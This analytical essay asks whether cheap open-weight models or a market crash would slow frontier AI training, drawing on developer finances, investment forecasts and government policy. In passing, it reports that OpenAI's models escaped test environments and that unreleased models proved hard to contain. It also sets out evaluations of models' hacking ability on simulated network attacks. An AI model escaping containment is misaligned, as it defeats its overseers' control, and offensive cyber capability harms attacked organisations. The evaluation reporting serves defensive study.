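Share prices fell again in November, but mostly for reasons other than free models. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported that Asian technology shares dropped on early signs of a Democratic win in the American midterm elections, which investors thought could slow AI spending. American shares then had their steepest fall since the tariff crisis of spring 2025. AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026) attributed the fall to fears of more regulation and a slower expansion of AI infrastructure. By 23 November, South Korea's Kospi index had fallen to nearly half its record high, according to International Business Times's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). Two days later, TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, fell 8.1%, according to The New Indian Express's *Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares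 fall* (2026).

If investors sold because they expected politicians to restrict data centres, an expected slowdown caused the falls, not the reverse. Such restrictions would also have a mixed effect on developers. They would make computing scarcer, which by Thompson's reasoning would help a developer with plenty of chips keep its prices high.

Phillips thinks that token prices and chip rents also contributed to the share falls, along with rising borrowing costs. Cheap tokens could also reduce investment through debt, without affecting developers' shares. Some data-centre companies issue bonds to build before they have tenants. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considered up to $300 billion of such bonds vulnerable if token prices stayed low. If lenders refused to finance more buildings, developers that still wanted to train models would have less computing capacity to rent.

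### Whether training slowed

Spending on AI infrastructure kept growing. Phillips reported in October that the largest American cloud companies were on track for $800 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and that Goldman Sachs forecast $1.1 trillion for 2027. Four of them had spent about $140 billion in 2023. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps produce them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

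The developers most exposed to cheap rivals were also spending more. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But these totals include inference, so they could rise even if a developer moved chips from training to serving customers.

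Release dates suggest that neither company had slowed much. When Moonshot announced K3 in July, the strongest public models were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But models are trained some time before they are released, so the companies could have committed most of the money for these two before token prices fell. OpenAI did pause some training in the summer and autumn, but it did so after its models escaped from test environments, not because they earned too little.

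A cut in spending need not slow progress by the same amount. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training made it use computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. A developer with the same improvement could train an equally good model with 60% less computing. Lambert points out that Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with far less capital than American ones, partly because catching up is cheaper than finding the next advance.

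### What cannot be separated

Nobody can observe how much companies would have spent if no strong open models existed. If they would have spent $900 billion in 2026 but instead spent $800 billion, open models deterred $100 billion of investment, even though spending rose. So the growth in capital expenditure refutes the claim that open models stop investment, but not Ball and Lambert's weaker claim that open models reduce it.

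If cheap open-weight models deterred investment, spending should have grown more slowly at Anthropic and OpenAI than at companies with large profits from other businesses, which cheap models should hurt less. In fact, from 2023 to 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing grew much faster than capital expenditure at the four largest cloud companies, which grew by about 75% a year. But the two developers started from a far smaller base, and the cloud companies build some of the data centres that the developers rent.

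Investment also takes time to respond. Companies that ordered buildings and chips in 2025 were still paying for them when token prices fell in 2026. Their 2027 budgets are the first they could set after both K3 and the price cuts. Goldman Sachs' forecast, made before the November share falls, implies growth of about 38%, half the earlier rate. Cheap models could be one reason for the slowdown, but so could higher borrowing costs, the election, or the difficulty of growing by 75% a year from $800 billion.

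## How long training can continue after revenue falls

Developers don't have to pay for training out of current sales, so a fall in revenue may not reduce their training budgets for years. They can use their own profits and savings, raise more money from outside investors, or get funding from a parent company with other income.

### Who covers the gap

OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. Its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors cited. If it had earned half as much and spent the same, the gap would have been $27.5 billion, so it would have needed less than a third more from investors. The bigger danger is that investors would respond to the lost revenue by refusing to fund the company at all. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's public share sale in 2027, so revenue could fall just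 as the company was trying to raise money from the public.

Google and Meta can pay for training from advertising revenue, which a price war over AI models would barely reduce. They would stop when their managers decided the money had a better use. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business.

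However, some of the parent companies' income comes from rival developers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that between May and October, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic couldn't pay, SpaceX and Google would each lose a very large customer as well as a competitor.

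### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's sales nearly cover its costs, and investors have given it a very large reserve. The company disclosed its finances in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, and added the third quarter a week later. In billions of dollars, the last two quarters were:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
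| Computing and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, which came to $2.0 billion in the third quarter and used no cash. By this measure, revenue could have fallen 15% before Anthropic had to draw on its savings. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) notes that cash flow was positive in the first half of the year partly because of when customers paid and when Anthropic paid its suppliers.

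The share of computing that goes to research is less clear. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives first-half costs of $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research and development. The second figure can't be computing alone, because Franzen puts all computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion. It may well include salaries, since subtracting $2.4 billion from Franzen's total leaves $6.55 billion, and adding the $3.15 billion that Anthropic spent on staff gives exactly $9.7 billion. If so, research and training took about 73% of the computing and serving customers took 27%. The split is rough because computing for free users might appear under another heading.

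Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers far exceed what its customers have committed to buy. By November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About 80% of its revenue comes from usage charges, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it earned in that quarter.

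Anthropic warns in the filing that it may have to lower its token prices, and to some extent it already has. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion. Halving that revenue would remove $8.5 billion a quarter, fourteen times as much.

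### How many months the cash would last

At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an undrawn credit line. Suppose that its revenue halved overnight and it changed nothing else:

1. Third-quarter revenue was $5.65 billion a month, so half is $2.83 billion.
2. With an adjusted margin of 15%, costs were 85% of revenue, or $4.80 billion a month. Computing took about $3.3 billion of this and everything else about $1.5 billion.
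3. The shortfall is $4.80 billion − $2.83 billion = $1.97 billion a month.
4. $146.6 billion ÷ $1.97 billion = 74 months.

Six years is too optimistic, because the computing bill will grow as new data centres open. The filing's totals don't show how much is due each month, so the table below uses several possible payment schedules. The last column adds the share sale in November, which raised $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders planned to sell about 3% of the shares in that sale, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the company probably received about $79 billion before fees.

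| Computing bill after revenue halves | Per month | Shortfall per month | Months covered in September | Months covered with the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $3.3 billion | $2.0 billion | 74 | 114 |
| $895.4 billion spread over 20 years | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion | 61 | 93 |
| $895.4 billion spread over 10 years | $7.5 billion | $6.2 billion | 24 | 37 |
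| $895.4 billion spread over 5 years | $14.9 billion | $13.6 billion | 11 | 17 |
| Keeps growing fourfold a year | $3.3 billion at first | Rises every month | 17 | 20 |

The last row uses Josh You's estimate of the growth rate, from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the largest share sale in history would fund only three more months of training.

The ten-year schedule is probably the most realistic of the three for the next few years. Some contracts run for 20 years, but one lease costs $125.2 billion over five years, and the SpaceX deals end in 2029. Other capacity will not start until 2028 or later, so early payments would be smaller. If Anthropic honoured its contracts and signed no new ones, it could probably keep training for about three years after losing half its revenue.

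That is a long time compared with the life of a model, but Anthropic's revenue also has to grow to cover the contracts. On the ten-year schedule, the company would have to earn about $108 billion a year to cover its costs, 59% more than its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks it needs hundreds of billions a year to recoup its spending. He also notes that in June only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic. If revenue stopped growing, it could therefore become a problem, but much more slowly than if revenue halved.

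The money might also run out suddenly. Anthropic warns that if it fails to meet certain obligations, other agreements could go into default and it could lose access to essential resources. But its suppliers would have reasons to give it more time. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Broadcom or Amazon might accept smaller payments to keep Anthropic from going bankrupt.

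### What a developer would cut first

A developer with enough cash to keep training for years may still stop much sooner, because under the investment rule, having cash is not a reason to start a run whose model won't earn back its cost.

Anthropic could most easily drop the computing it rents on short contracts, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. If revenue halved, dropping it would reduce the monthly shortfall from $2.0 billion to $0.3 billion, and the company's cash would last for decades if nothing else changed.

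Anthropic would then probably prioritize serving customers with its remaining chips and cut research and training first. Serving customers makes money immediately if the price is above the running cost, whereas a training run earns nothing for months. A developer can also stop a run at short notice, save the unfinished model and use the chips to serve customers.

How much they lost would depend on why revenue had fallen. The next table starts from the rough split of 27% for customers and 73% for research, and assumes that the short contracts provided half of the computing:

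| | Customers | Research and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Customers use half as much | 13 | 36 | 49 |
| Prices halve and usage stays the same | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Prices fall by two-thirds and usage rises by half | 40 | 9 | 49 |

Revenue halves in each of the last three rows, but research loses about half of its computing in the first of them and nearly nine-tenths in the last. The losses differ because customers who leave free up chips for research, while customers who stay at lower prices may need even more chips. A price collapse, which the proposal relies on, would therefore restrict training more than an equal loss of revenue from falling demand. The table overstates the cuts somewhat, because short contracts cost more per chip and provided less than half of the actual computing.

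Computing that a developer has already promised to buy has the opposite effect. It makes training more attractive, as committed money does in the game between two developers. Anthropic must pay for much of this computing whether or not it uses it, so cancelling a training run saves almost nothing unless customers or other companies want the chips.

Outside shareholders would have little say in whether Anthropic keeps training after its revenue falls. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The founders also have a strategic reason to protect research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

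### Cheap chips after a crash

If several developers cut back at once, data centre owners would have unrented chips. Like a developer with a finished model, an owner gains from any price above the running cost, which for chips is mostly power and upkeep. Rents could therefore fall a long way before owners switched the chips off.

Suppose a training run needs 200 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour it costs $600 million, so a developer that expects to earn $400 million from the model won't start it. If a crash lowers the rental price to $1, the run costs $200 million and is worth starting unless the crash also cuts the expected earnings by at least half. A developer that survived the crash with half its former budget could rent one and a half times as many chips as before.

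The companies most likely to benefit are those with other income, such as Google and Meta, and any developer that raised money before the crash. A developer locked into long contracts would still owe the old rent while its rivals rented the same chips for a third of the price. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments would become a serious handicap. It might have to renegotiate them or fail, and if it failed, its data centres would add to the supply of cheap chips.

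This supply would not last. With rents so low, companies would have little reason to order new chips or build new data centers, and the existing servers would wear out or become outdated within several years. A crash could therefore leave the surviving companies with more computing power at first but less later.

### Whether a crash would delay advanced AI

The main reason to expect a long delay is that AI progress has depended on rapid growth in computing power and the number of researchers, which in turn has depended on growing investment. If investment stopped growing, that growth would slow. Many other technologies depend less on growing investment. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion of cash and had no good way to invest it, so having less money would hardly have held back the iPhone.

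A fall in share prices need not reduce investment much, since the large cloud companies earn money from businesses that hold up well in a recession. But these earnings now offer less protection than they did, because the companies spend much more on data centres relative to their revenue, and more of the construction depends on lenders.

Even a sharp cut in investment would take time to affect training, because suppliers have already started building much of the computing that developers will use over the next few years. Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to obtain computing at different scales, in an analysis based on figures from 2025:

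| What a developer needs | Investment | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

If investors stopped paying for very large data centres today, developers might not notice the missing computing for two or three years. By then, new models could have persuaded investors to return. This makes it less likely that lower investment would lead to weaker models, which would then put off more investors. However, returning investors would have to wait another two or three years for the next data centres. If they stayed away for one year and then resumed at the old rate, each later level of computing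 would arrive about a year late.

Epoch AI expects growth in computing to slow even without a crash. Because the returns are so uncertain, it thinks investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, then wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the time between planning and release. On the trend Epoch used, a single developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer waits delay this to around 2035. Low prices could matter a great deal because investors would see them while deciding whether to pay for the next step.

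The same analysis gives two reasons why training might hold up for longer than investment. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the available chips. Companies can also build data centres much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI still doubts that companies can shorten the waits enough to prevent a slowdown, though it acknowledges that each tenfold increase might add only four months to the wait, rather than the eight or more it estimates.

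### How much computing a new model needs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms rather than more computing. This calls into question the usual assumption in the debate about a crash that better models need ever larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

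A run of that size is cheap for a company like Anthropic. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an H100 chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses about 30% of this capacity. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 93 million chip-hours and cost $280 million at $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter. Even if its revenue halved, it could pay for the run with about three days' sales.

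Anthropic could therefore still afford a single run of this kind unless its revenue fell enormously. But experiments take up most of a developer's computing, so the proposal can still slow a developer down by making it run fewer experiments. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI expects that researchers with less of it would find fewer improvements to their algorithms.

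Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, and that a developer with a constant budget would reach some goal in 12 months. If the developer loses half its computing but its algorithms improve as fast as before, it needs a sixfold gain from them instead of a threefold one. That takes about 20 months, a delay of 8 months. If running fewer experiments also halves the rate at which its algorithms improve, reaching the goal takes about 39 months, a delay of 27 months.

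The second case is better for someone who wants a slowdown, but it requires a developer to find half as many improvements on its own and to learn nothing from others. Researchers at richer companies would still run experiments, and some of their findings would spread through publications and staff who changed jobs. Much of that research would continue if a price collapse hurt only the developers without other income.

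## Reasons to train that do not depend on selling the model

The investment rule includes only what a model earns from its users. A developer, a parent company or a government may also gain from a model that nobody pays to use. If that gain is G, a run is worth starting when V + G exceeds F, so a fall in V may not stop it. In the game between two developers, a prize of 4 that did not depend on sales made both train again.

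### Using the model for research

A developer can use each model to help build the next. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and its AI agents could hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says the next stage could be "closing the loop", in which Claude would build and train its own successors, but that this is not inevitable. Axios' *Intelligence explosion* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. However, more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and Anthropic benefits if investors believe Clark's forecast.

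Mowshowitz's summary of the filing for Anthropic's share sale describes closing the loop as the core business plan. The passages that reporters have quoted are more cautious. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. Anthropic lists this as a risk because misaligned models could undermine the research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also thinks its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. If current models help develop later ones, a developer that skipped a training run because prices were low would fall behind on the next model too.

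Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. If a new model let it do 10% more research for the same money over six months, the extra research would otherwise have cost about $970 million. That is more than three times the $280 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But the final run is a small part of the cost of a new model, and most of the money goes to experiments and staff. To recover the whole $9.7 billion through extra research, the model would have to double the company's research output.

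Extra research is also worth little if the models that come out of it will sell for very little. What can survive a price collapse is a saving in the cost of training. Suppose that a developer's first run costs $100 million, and that each later one costs 30% less because the previous model did some of the work:

| Margin earned by each model | Result of the first run | Runs needed before the developer is ahead |
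|---|---|---|
| $80 million | −$20 million | 3 |
| $60 million | −$40 million | 5 |
| $40 million | −$60 million | 8 |

None of these first runs would pass the investment rule by itself, but all of them eventually pay off. Lower prices make the developer wait longer for that return, so a great deal depends on how long its backers are willing to wait. The example's assumptions favor the developer, because frontier runs have been getting more expensive and rivals that made the same savings would use them to cut prices.

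A price collapse may also lead developers to keep their best models to themselves, where followers cannot copy them. Suppose a developer can earn $140 million by selling a model, or preserve a research lead worth $100 million by using it only internally. It will sell the model, because that is worth more. If competition cuts the price by 30% and the margin falls to $80 million, as in the earlier example, keeping the model private is worth more. Training would continue, but anyone who judged the frontier by public releases would think it had slowed.

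Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. They were worried about safety, not prices, because the models had been hard to contain in tests. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company announced that it would stop selling its best models.

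OpenAI's staff seem to use models heavily before their public release. Willison (2026) noticed that the company's spending on AI per researcher accelerated in late July, and guessed that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. One proposal on Willison's blog would remove the advantage of early access. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. The proposal assumes that the frontier would then stop advancing, but a company in second place could use the model to train a better one, and would face the restriction only afterwards.

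Internal use gives a developer a reason to train, but it brings in no cash to meet commitments such as Anthropic's computing contracts. The developer could earn that cash by keeping its best model inside the company and selling products built on it, for example in science or mathematics. Customers would be paying for results that a free model might not match.

Anthropic's legal form also allows its directors to consider more than profit. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could use that purpose to defend an unprofitable training run or the decision to cancel a profitable one.

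### Training to sell something else

Companies that sell cloud computing, chips, advertising or robots may train a model at a loss if it increases their other profits. A free rival model weakens this motive too, because the company's own model is worth training only for the extra profit it brings over using the free one. Suppose a frontier model costs $250 million to train and would bring a cloud company $300 million of profit from new customers. If the company could earn $240 million by hosting a free model instead, its own model would add only $60 million, so it would not train one.

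A small improvement can be worth a lot to a very large business. If a better model raised an advertising company's $200 billion of annual sales by 1%, the company would take in another $2 billion, enough to pay for eight such runs. However, it might get the same improvement from a small model trained only to predict which advertisements people will click on. A robot maker needs a model trained on vision and movement, so cheap text models would not necessarily replace its own. Both companies would have reasons to keep training, but mostly for particular tasks and perhaps not at the frontier of general ability.

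A chip maker could also help pay for other companies' training runs. In the example based on Taylor's model, an expected free release reduced the value of an upgrade to $200 million, so a developer would not pay $250 million to train it. If half of that $250 million would go on new chips, and the chip maker keeps 70% of the price as profit, it would make $87.5 million from the run. A $60 million discount would make the run worth starting for the developer and still leave the chip maker with $27.5 million. A chip maker has little reason to offer this during a shortage, when it can sell every chip at full price, but it might after a crash.

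Google's and Meta's spending shows that companies with other income will pay for frontier models, but not how much they would spend if they could never sell those models. As SOC Investment Group complained, the largest technology companies have not disclosed how much revenue their AI products bring in, let alone how much those products add to advertising or cloud sales.

### Government money

In the discussion of Taylor's model, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that open models can weaken companies' motive to race while strengthening that of governments. Dai reasoned that a government may care less about lost sales than about whether one country gets far enough ahead to defeat all the others.

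Suppose winning would be worth $1 trillion to a government and a serious attempt would cost $50 billion. If the government is so far behind that it has a 1% chance of winning, the attempt has an expected value of $10 billion, so the government spends its money on something else. If its researchers learn enough from an open model to raise the chance to 10%, the expected value rises to $100 billion, even if nobody will ever pay to use the result.

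The same release could discourage a government that was already ahead, since it would help the others stay close. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 30% to 3%, it would no longer find the attempt worthwhile, though it would carry on if the chance fell only to 20%. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for a country that is behind but could still catch up. He offered it as a possibility and gave no example of a government that had behaved this way.

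Francis (2026), who runs a company that makes AI for police forces, wants the leading country to pay for training. He thinks the first country to develop AI that improves itself may gain a permanent military advantage, so it makes no sense to leave its development to private investors and customers. If cheap Chinese models ruined American developers, he would have the US government guarantee or directly finance the developers' training runs. The government and its partners would have the full models, and the public would get weakened versions. He sees a precedent in Claude Fable, a less capable version of Claude Mythos. Anthropic has offered Mythos only to the government and selected cybersecurity customers.

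A government grant or loan guarantee could lead a developer to start a training run that would otherwise lose money on average. Suppose a run costs $250 million and is equally likely to produce a model that earns $300 million or one that earns $100 million. The average is $200 million, so a developer spending its own money would not start. A grant of a little over $50 million would make the run profitable on average. If the government instead guaranteed a loan for the full cost, the developer would keep $50 million if the model sold well and lose nothing if it didn't, but the government would owe $150 million in the bad case, or $75 million on average. A guarantee can look free because the government pays only when a model fails, and it encourages developers to take bigger risks.

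Under Francis' plan, the government would eventually pay for all training and be the main user of the results. It would have reason to train as fast as it thought necessary to stay ahead of China, and to concentrate on cyber warfare, weapons and AI research. People who support a price collapse because they want a slowdown could get a faster and more secret race. Francis acknowledges that subsidies may be unnecessary, because customers may keep paying for American models even if they cost more to run.

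Developers might seek government money themselves. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggested that after a crash they would turn to defence contracts, since the Pentagon had already hired Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper presented a crash only as a possibility, and the advances of 2026 have disproved one of its reasons for concern, that models had stopped improving much. But developers could need new income even if their models kept improving, because a free rival can take away the profit from a very good model.

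A government that pays for a model will probably want to decide how to use it. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld that decision in September. Anthropic could refuse because it had plenty of other customers, but a developer that depended on the Pentagon to fund its next training run would find it much harder to do so.

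Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose public ownership for a different purpose. Their essay, first published in *The Guardian*, proposes putting the failed developers' research under congressional oversight, as in a national laboratory, and running the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratory would make its models open and try to make them useful to the public, but would not try to build AI that replaces people.

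Nationalisation would probably slow training. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for separate runs as they compete, whereas a public laboratory could do a single run and limit its size. Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels, and they accept that some would leave for any private developers that still paid more. If Google survived the crash, it might hire the best of them and continue the race. One reader of the essay objected that no bailout was needed because somebody would buy the pieces of a failed company, but that buyer could also keep training. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks that stood out in Anthropic's filing, but this plan and Francis' are both still proposals.

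Chatham House thinks China's developers could endure a crash better than American ones because they draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital. But it also says they concentrate on practical uses and gradual improvements. Francis adds that they have much less money than American developers and limited access to advanced chips. State support may keep them training through a crash, but on smaller runs than American developers can afford today.

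### Protecting developers' sales

A government can make cheap rivals harder to use instead of paying for training, which restores some of the market value that frontier models lost to those rivals. American officials began to discuss this soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, considered Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and that officials would look into them in the coming weeks. At the time, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

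The officials had not proved their allegation when Axios reported it. American agencies' accusations against six Chinese companies also do not measure the effect of copying. A government that wanted to protect American developers might not need proof, because suspicion alone can deter cautious customers.

Dean Ball had predicted that officials would discourage the use of Chinese models, which Francis calls a "soft-ban". An outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, since anyone can download the weights. But banks, hospitals and other regulated companies might avoid the models if officials warned against them. Francis was still describing a soft-ban as a possibility on 19 August, a month after K3's announcement.

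The example based on Taylor's model gives an idea of the effect. Without the free model, the upgrade was worth $300 million, and with a free model worth $2.50 a day from day 100, it was worth $200 million. Suppose that official warnings deter half the customers from using the new free model:

1. In the first 100 days, the upgrade adds $1 a day for each of 1 million customers, or $100 million.
2. For the remaining 200 days, it still adds $1 a day for each of the 500,000 customers who heed the warnings. That is another $100 million.
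3. The other 500,000 will pay only 50 cents a day more than the free model is worth, and would have paid nothing for the old closed model. They add $50 million.

The total is $250 million, so the warnings restore half the lost value and a run costing that much breaks even. The real effect could be much smaller, because few businesses on Ramp's platform used such models in the first place. However, developers might feel less pressure to cut prices. The warnings would also have little effect on American open-weight models or on customers in other countries.

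Measures against distillation could have more effect, because the return on a training run depends heavily on how soon a free model follows. If they delayed an equally good free model from four months after the upgrade to six, the upgrade would earn $180 million instead of $120 million. Sanctions that cut off a Chinese developer's income could likewise delay its next model, though they could not withdraw the last one it released.

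According to Axios, critics including David Sacks say that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies, and supporters of open models fear that rules against distillation would also catch independently developed models. OpenAI said that progress in Chinese models was no argument against openness. The government has also reduced the value of American models at times. According to Francis, it restricted Fable for fear that people would use it as a cyber weapon, and Anthropic released the model again only about a week before K3 appeared.

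China's official policy supports open models. In August 2025, the State Council's guidelines for spreading AI through the economy promised support for open-source communities and for projects with international influence. But Chinese authorities have also discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models. If they did, American developers would face less competition and could charge more, which would help pay for their training runs.

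### What public money could sustain

A government could easily afford a single frontier training run. Congress oversees about $200 billion of research and development, by Schneier and Sanders' figure, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about 0.14% of that. Funding a whole developer would cost much more. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If research and training take 73% of that, as in the rough split given earlier, the government would have to pay about $29 billion a year for one company's research computing, before salaries.

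Congress could provide the $29 billion if it considered the work a military priority. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the sum would reach $116 billion after one year and $464 billion after two, more than twice the entire federal research portfolio. Public money could more easily maintain frontier training at its present size than match the growth that private investors have funded.

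## Harm done by cheap models and by a crash

A fall in the market value of models could slow frontier training but still do a lot of damage. How much damage depends on what causes the fall. If someone releases a strong model for free, criminals can download it too. If closed developers cut their prices instead, they can still monitor how people use their models. A sudden crash would hurt lenders and workers who may never have used the models.

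### Misuse of models that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can look for criminals among its users and cut them off. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which it banned. Nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after releasing it.

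In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated how soon open models acquire the hacking abilities of closed ones. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from some that suit a novice to some that usually take ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI matched two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models from Anthropic:

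| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Closest match on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and it could not predict how soon open models would match them.

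AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The simulated network had no defenders, and each model started with access to it. K3 therefore threatens small, badly protected organisations more than well-defended ones.

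AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. A free release deters training by shortening that gap. In the example based on Taylor's model, each month cut from the gap lowers the value of an upgrade by $30 million and leaves defenders one month less to prepare. If training then slows, they regain some of that time. In the earlier example, a follower that did some of its own research was three and a half months behind the leader, but took six months to catch up once the leader stopped.

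Low prices add to the danger by letting attackers try more often. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 could make 10 attempts with Opus, 18 with GLM-5.2 or 714 with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

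Closed models can be cheap enough for this too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of hacking challenges on which AI had given human participants no statistically significant help. When the researchers gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

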